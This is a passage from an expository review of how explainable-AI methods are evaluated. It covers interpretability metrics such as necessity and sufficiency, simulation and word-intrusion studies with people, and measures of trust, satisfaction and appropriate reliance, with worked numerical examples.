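- operational requirements, such as how people interact with it and what they need to know beforehand;
- usability, which covers eleven properties, including several close to the Co-12;
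- safety, including privacy and security;
- validation, meaning the studies with people or artificial data that support the method.

The safety heading covers risks that most lists of explanation quality ignore. Some models classify a new case by finding the most similar cases in the training data, so explaining a prediction can reveal other people's records. An explanation that gives exact thresholds may also help someone manipulate the model. Sokol and Flach suggest shorter or vaguer explanations as a partial remedy, but these would usually be less complete.

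The sheets' separate heading for validation is probably the most useful part for a reader who wants to know whether the method helps people. A sheet could describe a fast, private and concise method and still show under this heading that nobody had tested it with users.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most comprehensive recent list. It sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and links them to seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. It also classifies the metrics by what they require. Some need only the explanation and the input, while others need changes to the input, a retrained model or a dataset with known answers. These requirements matter when judging a particular explanation of a particular model, because tests that use a modified model or special data provide evidence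 about the method in general rather than about that explanation.

The lists use terms inconsistently. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean reflecting the model's true reasoning, which Nauta and colleagues call "correctness". Sokol and Flach use "completeness" for how well an explanation extends to other cases, and suggest measuring it by the share of the dataset the explanation applies to. Two papers that both report 90% completeness may have measured different things, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing them.

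### Five dimensions for mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can test an explanation by changing the network itself, for example by switching off a circuit (a group of connected parts) that they claim produces some behaviour. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that results are hard to compare because each method has its own tests. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they represent internal activity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors (patterns added to the activity) by how much they change behaviour, even though all three can be used to steer a model.

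Barez and colleagues propose testing every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance that a method assigns to each part matches the effect of changing that part.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- Stability: whether the findings survive a different random starting point, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input.
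- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- Human interpretability: whether people can understand the explanation and use it to predict or repair the model.

Let S be a set of parts, B a behaviour, and M the model's average performance on inputs that call for B. To switch parts off, researchers replace their activity with reference values, such as averages. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency are then:

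Necessity(S, B) = 1 − M(with S switched off) / M(intact model)

Sufficiency(S, B) = M(with everything except S switched off) / M(intact model)

Suppose a language model names capital cities correctly 80% of the time, and a researcher claims that a circuit of 12 parts is responsible. With the circuit switched off, accuracy falls to 20%, so necessity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. With only the circuit active, accuracy is 48%, so sufficiency is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The circuit accounts for much of the model's accuracy, but other parts of the model also contribute.

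Both scores are needed because networks often contain backup circuits. If a second circuit can do the same job as the first, switching off the first might lower accuracy only to 76%, giving a necessity of 0.05. The first circuit alone might still reach 72%, giving a sufficiency of 0.90. Someone who measured only necessity would conclude that the first circuit hardly mattered.

The formulas also do not correct for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that has lost the ability entirely would still get about 25% right. Necessity would then be 1 − 0.25/0.80 = 0.69, even if the circuit were indispensable. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts, which helps in interpreting such a score.

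Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If the target behaviour is recalling capitals, and switching off the circuit reduces performance by 60 percentage points on capitals, 20 on arithmetic and none on grammar, specificity is 60/80 = 0.75. A researcher who left arithmetic out of the comparison would report 60/60 = 1.

The measure closest to practical use is debugging utility:

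Debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | without explanation)

Here P is the probability that a person repairs an error in the model. If engineers fix 30 of 50 errors with explanations and 24 of 50 comparable errors without them, debugging utility is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.31, so the explanations might make no difference or even reduce the chance of a repair. A study would need roughly 270 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.12.

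This measure requires participants, so Barez and colleagues' framework extends beyond functionally grounded evaluation. An experiment would be human-grounded if volunteers repaired a toy model, and application-grounded if engineers repaired the model they were responsible for.

Barez and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point and acknowledge several limits. Other formulas may suit some purposes better, and the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Testing all five dimensions takes a lot of computing, and the studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective. Results depend on the task, since a method that explains factual recall well may do poorly on reasoning. An explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may also be opaque to experts in the model's subject, and vice versa.

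The choice of formula can matter a great deal. One of their measures of completeness, loss recovery, applies when researchers replace a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Loss is a number that falls as predictions improve, and the measure is

(loss with reconstruction − loss with activity removed) / (original loss − loss with activity removed).

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4. If removing the activity raises the loss to 6.0, the score is 0.90. If a more disruptive removal method raises the loss to 10.0, the same reconstruction scores 0.95. Barez and colleagues allow several removal methods, so two laboratories could follow the framework and get different scores for the same autoencoder.

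### Weighing the scores and judging their use

Scores on separate properties don't determine which explanation is best. Suppose method A has a correctness of 0.9 and produces six rules, while method B has a correctness of 0.6 and produces one. To combine these figures, a researcher has to turn the number of rules into a compactness score. If that score falls linearly from one at no rules to zero at ten, compactness is 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, and with equal weights B wins by 0.75 to 0.65. If the score reaches zero at twenty rules instead, the same explanations have a compactness of 0.70 and 0.95, and A wins by 0.80 to 0.775.

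Nauta and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that researchers display the whole profile, for example as a chart or a set of labels like those on consumer products. They accept any trade-off that the researcher can justify, and expect the right balance to vary with the application. This seems sensible, but whoever chooses the method must still do the hardest part of the comparison. An auditor with a month might reasonably choose A, while a doctor with two minutes might prefer B. Neither could tell from the profile whether a correctness of 0.9 is good enough, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

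A method can also score well on nearly everything and still mislead its users. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 could come from a healthy 80-year-old or a sick 40-year-old. A model can tell them apart by subtracting half the person's age from the reading, which gives 100 for every healthy person and 120 for every sick one.

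An explanation that gives the weights of the two features (1 for blood pressure and −0.5 for age) is short, exact, complete and repeatable. But a doctor who sees the negative weight for age may wrongly conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease. Or the doctor may know that age is irrelevant and reject a model that makes no mistakes.

Haufe and colleagues call features like age suppressor variables, because they improve predictions by removing irrelevant variation from other features. They also analyse a case where one feature contains signal and noise, and another contains only correlated noise. The best linear model gives the second feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the feature unrelated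 to the answer gets a slightly larger absolute weight than the one that contains the signal.

LIME and many other popular methods assign importance to suppressor variables. They may still describe the model correctly, since the model in the blood pressure example does need the person's age. The error comes from treating a description of the model as a list of things related to the disease, and a higher correctness score would not prevent that.

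Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state formally what an explanation is for and to test methods on data where they know the right answer. For example, if the purpose is to find features related to a disease, a method should assign importance only to features that have a statistical association with it. This requirement would rule out many existing methods for this purpose. Testing methods this way would not show whether doctors who know that age is only a correction make better decisions when they see the weights.

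## Simplified tasks with human participants

Human-grounded evaluation tests whether people understand an explanation, using a simplified task to keep the cost down. For the pneumonia list, an online volunteer might read the rules and a description of an invented patient, then work out the risk that the model assigns. The volunteer follows the rules to an answer, as a doctor would, but without the doctor's medical knowledge, the time pressure of a busy ward, or any danger to a patient if the answer is wrong. A doctor is also free to ignore the list, while the volunteer could only guess without it. Researchers can restore some of these conditions, for example by setting a time limit, but restoring all of them would mean running the real task.

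### Forced choice

In a forced choice between two explanations of the same prediction, each method's score is the share of choices it wins, so 50% means no preference. Researchers should randomise which explanation appears on the left. They should also include some pairs with a decoy, such as the explanation of another patient's prediction. If people prefer method A to method B 70% of the time but prefer A to a decoy only 55% of the time, their preference probably has little to do with the patient.

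This design measures whether explanations look right to participants, so it has the same weakness as anecdotal evidence, and recruiting more people would not fix it.

Simplified tasks are better when they ask a question with a known answer. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose the better of two text classifiers by reading explanations of their predictions. The researchers had measured both classifiers' accuracy, so they could mark the answers and compare workers who saw explanations from different methods. Adding a group that sees only the predictions would show whether the explanations help at all.

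### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the score is the share of a participant's predictions that match the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that the task is often trivial if participants see an explanation of the same prediction they have to make, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. A LIME explanation, for instance, can include the output of the simple model that imitates the original, and participants can just copy it. Their own version has four steps:

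1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The result is the change in score between steps 2 and 4. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to see the examples with or without explanations. Suppose ten people in each group study a model that recommends whether to admit pneumonia patients, then predict its recommendations for 16 new patients. The model's recommendations are correct for half of these patients. The table gives invented figures for the average number of correct predictions per person.

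| New patients | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 whom the model gets right | 7 | 7 |
| 8 whom the model gets wrong | 3 | 5 |
| All 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |

The explanations raise the score by 12.5 percentage points, entirely because participants predict the model's mistakes better. With only 160 answers per group, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and probably more, since answers from the same person tend to be similar.

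Hase and Bansal also made the model wrong on half of the test inputs. If the model in the example were right about 14 of the 16 patients, people with the same abilities would score about 81% without explanations and 84% with them. Both groups would do well mainly by judging the patients correctly, so the explanations would make little difference to their scores.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted people's incomes from personal records. When forward and counterfactual simulation results were combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from a baseline of about 71%. No method had a clear effect on the film reviews. Most confidence intervals extended 9 or 10 points either way, so some of the other methods may also have helped. However, two of the 20 comparisons showed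 statistically significant improvements, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

They also had no group that studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. Practice probably didn't have a large effect, because scores with several methods hardly changed or even fell.

### Counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose asking participants what must change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead show participants an edited input and ask what the model will output. Participants also see the original input, the model's output for it and an explanation. This version is easier to run on a large scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to test explanations of language models' answers. The score is again the share of correct predictions, and the control group sees everything except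 the explanation. About half of the edits should change the model's output, so that participants can't do well by always answering "no change".

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model classified it as negative. The Anchor method had explained the original prediction with the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are usually positive. Even if that rule was accurate, it didn't apply to a review without the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after people had seen explanations. The most successful method in counterfactual simulation explained each prediction by showing a typical example that the model treated as similar. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points from a baseline of about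 63%, with a confidence interval from 1 to 18.

Counterfactual questions take more work than simulation questions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, participants spent nearly two minutes on each counterfactual question and about 50 seconds on each simulation question. They also found the counterfactual questions difficult, perhaps because they had to simulate the model several times in a row. Participants who saw explanations took about as long as those who didn't.

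Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, argue that both kinds of simulation can rigorously test faithfulness as well as clarity. This is partly true, since a false account of the model will often lead people to wrong predictions. But, as with fidelity, a high score doesn't prove that an explanation correctly describes how the model reaches its outputs.

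### The word-intrusion test

A topic model finds themes, or topics, in a collection of documents and represents each one as a set of word probabilities. People usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words. Researchers had mostly judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words in documents left out of its training data. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models with higher likelihoods also had topics that made more sense to people.

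"Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Each question combined the five most probable words from a topic with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Online workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", for example, nearly everyone picks "apple". Eight people answered each question, and the score, called model precision, was the share who found the intruder. Random guessing would score about 17%.

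One low-scoring topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the word that was not from the topic.

The correlated topic model, which allows for some topics tending to occur together, usually had the best likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave a typical unseen word about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler and very popular model. But its topics had the lowest precision overall, and across the models, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. It also did worst on a second test, in which people read the title and opening sentences of a document and picked the one topic out of four that the model had not assigned to the document.

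This is good evidence that held-out likelihood is a poor proxy for coherent topics, but the correlated model may not be as bad as it looks. Chang and colleagues note that its intruders could come from a closely related topic, which would make them hard to spot even in a coherent list. They also removed names from the documents because early trials had required too much general knowledge from participants, but a historian searching a newspaper archive might care most about the topics those names define.

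Doshi-Velez and Kim classify word intrusion as forward simulation because participants have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. However, participants rely on their own sense of which words belong together and learn little about how the model would treat a new document, so the test seems closer to a measure of plausibility.

### Which kinds of complexity matter

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents the experiments with imaginary aliens as a way to decide which kinds of complexity a model should avoid. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each kind:

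- size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules and 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion;
- new concepts, with 1, 3 or 5 of them, either named and defined separately or written out within the rules;
- repetition, with the relevant terms appearing 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Every participant answered forward simulation, counterfactual and verification questions. The verification questions asked whether a suggested food or medicine agreed with the rules. New concepts slowed participants down most and repetition least. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains after correction for the number of tests.

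This order was the same for all three kinds of question, but participants took longer on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation and made more mistakes. In the medicine experiment on size, a person with a 90% chance of getting a simulation question right would have had about a 69% chance on a counterfactual one. Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could use forward simulation alone and get the same results for less money. That seems reasonable for identifying which rules are hard to follow. But all three exercises consist of applying rules, so their agreement is weak evidence about tasks such as deciding whether to trust a model.

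Other results are less uniform. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier round of the experiments, also linked complexity to slower answers with little effect on accuracy. However, it found that repetition slowed people too. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage et al. used people's responses to guide the search for an interpretable model, and the results tended to favour different proxies on different datasets.

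Complex explanations may cause more errors when people have to hurry. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people preferred guessing to running out of time. They expected that with a time limit, the explanations that had slowed people down would cause mistakes instead.

*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its 186 participants played soldiers at a checkpoint, classifying approaching vehicles as civilian or hostile. One group learned a short decision tree that lets a vehicle pass if it has more than one occupant, and otherwise treats it as hostile if it fails to slow down or if there are other signs of a threat. A second group learned a complete tree that always checks all three cues, and a third learned a table of all eight combinations of cues. The three models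 classify every vehicle identically, so they are equally accurate.

Participants studied their model for three minutes and then watched videos of vehicles that reached the checkpoint in about 17 to 28 seconds. The average error rate was 10.1% with the short tree, 12.6% with the complete tree and 13.1% with the table. These differences were small but statistically significant. There was no condition without time pressure, so the experiment can't show that the pressure caused them. In a later surprise memory test, 93.5% of the short-tree group reproduced their model perfectly, compared with 79.0% of the complete-tree group and 48.4% of the table group. Almost none of the participants had military experience, and the mix of vehicles did not match what soldiers see at real checkpoints.

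### Control, cost and forced attention

Simplified tasks let researchers change one thing at a time. Keller and colleagues could rule out model accuracy as an explanation for their results because all three models gave the same answers, and Lage and colleagues could rule out prior knowledge by asking about aliens. On a hospital ward, doctors would differ in what they knew about pneumonia, and other influences on their decisions might hide the effect of a slightly longer rule list.

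These tasks are also cheap. Chang and colleagues paid 7 to 15 cents for a set of ten questions. At that rate, getting eight answers about every topic in all their models would cost between about $100 and $220. Lage and colleagues paid $3 per completed session, or at most $2,700 for 900 people. The same amount would buy 18 hours of doctors' time at $150 an hour. Lage and colleagues kept only people who passed the practice questions, so their results describe people who are fairly good at following logical rules.

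The most serious weakness of these tasks is that they make people pay attention to the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues give Lage and colleagues' experiments as an example. They argue that people treat thinking as work and often take mental shortcuts, even when diagnosing patients. A person making a real decision can skip an explanation that they would have to study if their job were to predict the model's output. In Buçinca and colleagues' own simplified task, participants saw photographs of meals, the true fat content and an explanation, and had to predict what an AI system would decide about the fat. Since they already knew the right answer, they only had to think about the system. The researchers then compared this task with one in which people made the decisions themselves.

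Requiring participants to read an explanation can change which explanation appears better. Suppose explanation A improves readers' decisions by 20 percentage points, and explanation B improves them by 10. In a simplified task everyone reads both, so A appears better. If only a quarter of busy doctors on a ward read A because it is long, while three quarters read B, the average improvement is 5 points for A and 7.5 for B. A researcher could put the explanation behind a button and count how many participants open it, but volunteers with nothing else to do would probably open it more often than doctors.

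## What to measure in people: trust, satisfaction, mental models and performance

Researchers who run a study with people choose the task and the outcome to measure separately. If volunteers apply the pneumonia list to invented patients, researchers could ask them to rate how clear it is or count their correct answers. Doctors could use the list on a ward for a month and then just fill in a questionnaire about whether they liked it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wouldn't count that study as application-grounded, because nobody measured how well the doctors did their job.

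In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a set of outcomes to measure for researchers in an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The table lists the main ones.

| Outcome | Meaning | Sample item or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How far users feel that they understand the system | Rate agreement with "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" |
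| Trust | Users' attitude that the system will help them when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose | Rate agreement with "I am confident in the tool" |
| Mental model | What users believe the system does, and why | Predict the system's output for a new case and give reasons |
| Task performance | How well users do the job with the system | Count correct decisions in a fixed time |

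Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations would give users a good mental model, which would lead to appropriate trust and good performance. A later version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls this chain deficient as a psychological model. A researcher could infer the other outcomes from a satisfaction questionnaire only if every link in the chain held.

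### Satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues built their satisfaction scale by writing nine statements based on attributes from the psychological literature, such as completeness and usefulness. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If s is the share who chose "essential" or "useful", the content validity ratio is 2s − 1, so it is 1 if everyone approves of a statement and 0 if half do. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, which means approval of about 80% and 72%. Hoffman and colleagues cited a benchmark of 0.50. Many people found one statement, about irrelevant details, confusing, and the researchers dropped it, which left eight.

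They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different items agree. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is high (the maximum is 1). This is evidence of consistency but not of construct validity, because eight paraphrases of the wrong question would also have a high alpha.

Only one test checked whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers running the test wrote bad ones with irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p < 0.08).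 These totals also can't come from the scale as published, because its eight items are worth at most 5 points each, for a maximum of 40.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, and later researchers have accepted this. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), for example, calls it a validated scale. That seems to overstate the evidence, because *Measures for explainable AI* describes the tests as small-scale and adds that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It also shortens the scale to seven items by dropping the one about knowing when to trust the system.

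Satisfaction is also hard to separate from self-rated understanding. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) analysed 996 sets of ratings from 166 people and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two. The researchers still kept them as separate outcomes because earlier work treats them as different concepts.

### Trust

Hoffman and colleagues assembled their trust scale from older questionnaires, mainly one that Cahour and Forzy developed for people learning to use cruise control. The 2023 version has eight items, and some of them would lower a well-informed user's score, such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A doctor who knows that the pneumonia list is wrong about one patient in five, and which patients those tend to be, should strongly disagree with that item and would get a lower trust score than a colleague who had never noticed a mistake.

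A higher trust score is therefore not always better. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is, and to tell whether it does, they need separate evidence about the system as well as a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a study, since a conspicuous error can destroy it quickly.

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research comes from earlier work on automation. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 with seven positive items, such as "The system is dependable", and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive". They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the scores on the negative items and average all twelve.

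In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on 1,485 people. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed, with the car apparently not slowing for a pedestrian or the chatbot giving wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. A statistical model with a single trust factor fitted the participants' answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, but it met the usual standard on only two of four measures of fit. The researchers had expected it to fail one of the other two, which is sensitive to large samples, but it also missed the standard on the last measure by a wide margin. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so they usually, but not always, moved in opposite directions.

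Averaging trust and distrust scores can hide differences between users. Suppose one user scores 5 out of 7 for both trust and distrust, perhaps because the system is usually right but sometimes alarming. Another feels less strongly either way and scores 4 for trust and 3.6 for distrust. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all the items gives both users an overall score of 4.17. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, which also lets researchers check whether an explanation makes people distrust a system that deserves it.

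### Mental models

A user's mental model is harder to measure because people can't always put what they believe into words. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven methods, including these:

- Prediction: users predict what the system will do, as in forward simulation, but also rate their confidence and give their reasons.
- Thinking aloud: users describe their reasoning while they work.
- Diagramming: users draw the system's parts and how they affect each other.
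- Glitch detection: users look for mistakes that researchers have planted in an explanation.
- Comparison with an expert: users list what is right and wrong with an explanation, then compare their list with an expert's.

Hoffman and colleagues score answers given in words or diagrams by breaking them into simple statements. In their example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains six, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The share of these that a user also gives is a measure of completeness, but it doesn't account for false beliefs. A user who gives four of the six and adds three false statements scores 67% for completeness, though only 57% of the user's statements are correct.

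The methods can disagree. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated factory well with a limited and sometimes incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend more than one method. To save effort, they suggest studying the mental models of only 10 to 12 participants and, if these match performance, measuring performance alone in later studies. This is a weak check, since with 12 people only a correlation above about 0.58 is statistically significant.

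Asking people to explain a system can also improve their understanding of it. This is useful in training but a problem in an experiment, because the question changes the understanding it is meant to measure. Researchers can limit the problem by asking such questions only after they have measured performance.

Many studies ask people whether they understand. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user experiments, researchers study understanding more than any other outcome and often measure it with ratings on a five- or seven-point scale. Like satisfaction scales, these ratings measure a feeling. In an experiment by Chromik and others, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test.

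### Performance and reliance

Performance measures depend on the job. For the pneumonia list, researchers could count the correct admission decisions doctors make in an hour, or the practice cases they need to reach a set standard. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests repeating the measurement with the explanations turned off, which would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

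Performance also depends on what people do with the system's advice. Reliance means following the advice, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. A doctor may distrust the list but follow it because the hospital requires it, or trust it and still overrule it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

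To measure reliance, researchers usually ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two simple measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people move towards the advice:

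Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a doctor first estimates a 10% risk, sees the list's estimate of 18% and settles on 14%, the weight of advice is 4/8 = 0.5. None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) split it into two scores. Both use only the cases where the person and the system disagree at first and one of them is right.

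Suppose a doctor decides whether to admit each of 100 patients, then sees a recommendation based on the rule list. The doctor's initial decision is right for 70 patients and the recommendation for 80. Both are right for 60 patients and both are wrong for 10, which leaves 30 disagreements:

| | Doctor follows the list | Doctor keeps the initial decision |
|---|---|---|
| List is right (20 patients) | 16 | 4 |
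| List is wrong (10 patients) | 7 | 3 |

The scores are:

Relative AI reliance = correct switches / all disagreements where the advice is right = 16/20 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance = correct refusals / all disagreements where the advice is wrong = 3/10 = 0.30

This doctor usually accepts good advice but rarely resists bad advice. The simpler measures don't reveal this problem. If the doctor never changes a decision that already matches the advice, the agreement fraction is 93% and the switch fraction is 77%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, which looks like a success.

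An older approach counts every case. The list was right about 80 patients, and the doctor ended up with the right answer for 76 of them, so this approach would report 95%. But the doctor had already decided correctly about 60 of these patients, so most of that figure comes from cases where the doctor and the list already agreed. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases because they don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

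Researchers need both scores. A doctor who always obeyed the list would have a relative AI reliance of 1, a relative self-reliance of 0 and an accuracy of 80%, slightly better than the doctor in the example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case where one combined figure would mislead. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The explanations hadn't helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

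A low score for self-reliance isn't always the user's fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best possible result from combining their predictions with the system's. In the example, the list is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If nothing else distinguishes those patients, the best policy is to follow the list every time, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The doctor, at 79%, is close to that limit. A perfect score on both measures would give 90%, but the doctor could reach that only if the patient's record or the explanation contained some clue to the list's mistakes. If neither did, it would be reasonable to attribute the low score to the explanation rather than the doctor.

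Individual scores for self-reliance are very noisy, because a participant who sees 16 cases may face only one or two disagreements in which the advice is wrong. Researchers also need to know what each person decided before seeing the prediction, which is hard to record on many wards because the prediction would appear along with the patient's record.

### A satisfied, trusting user who is wrong

Suppose the pneumonia list includes the rule that patients with asthma have a low risk of dying. A doctor reads the list, finds it clear and gives it the highest ratings for satisfaction and trust. The doctor is at first inclined to admit a patient with asthma, but follows the list's recommendation and sends the patient home.

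The questionnaires and the agreement and switch fractions all indicate success. A prediction task doesn't reveal the problem either, since the doctor can apply the rule perfectly, but an open question might. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests asking users whether they can imagine situations in which the system would make bad decisions. A doctor who couldn't name asthma would have revealed a dangerous gap in understanding.

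The mistake should show up in relative self-reliance, since the doctor abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice. But researchers can measure this only if they know the right decision. They can't get it from hospital records, because the asthma patients in those records received intensive care. Experienced doctors would need to judge what each patient required. Researchers should also report results for asthma separately. If 3 of 100 patients have asthma, getting all three wrong lowers overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

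Other users misunderstand the system itself, and testing their mental model can reveal this. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Some received useful explanations, such as that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Others received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits. Both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, but on a later test without help, those given useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those given empty ones.

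A user can also make good decisions while misunderstanding the system, as the people who ran the simulated factory did. Performance measures would not detect this, but a test of the user's mental model could.

### What studies measure

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that researchers most commonly measure trust by self-report, often with questions they wrote themselves. It also found several studies in which people's reported trust did not match their behaviour. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) likewise notes that most earlier studies ask people directly about trust, with items such as "I trust the system's predictions".

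Studies word their questions about trust very differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions about whether people trusted an AI system to grade injuries correctly, whether an application increased their trust in AI predictions, and whether they tend to trust machines in general. The first concerns a specific judgement, the second a change in attitude, and the third a personality trait, so the answers aren't comparable even though the studies all report them under trust.

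These reviews don't give a reliable figure for how often studies use validated scales, but the available estimates are discouraging. Scharowski and colleagues cite one review's estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires, and another's that more than half change the wording of the original scale. Researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works, and most report no evidence of its quality. Only 6% of papers on human interaction with AI measure distrust.

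Behavioural measures are becoming more common in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025. The table shows how many used each measure.

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
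| Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Self-rated confidence | 8 |
| An established trust-in-automation scale | 5 |
| Other ratings of perceived trust | 4 |

These figures overstate how often researchers measure behaviour, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Even in the studies they included, researchers focused more on people who accept wrong advice than on people who reject good advice. Most of the measures also treat advice as either right or wrong, which suits a decision about admission better than a long, partly correct answer from a language model. And 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so the measurements mostly come from people who don't do the job in question.

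## Testing explanations on real work: the fraud-detection studies

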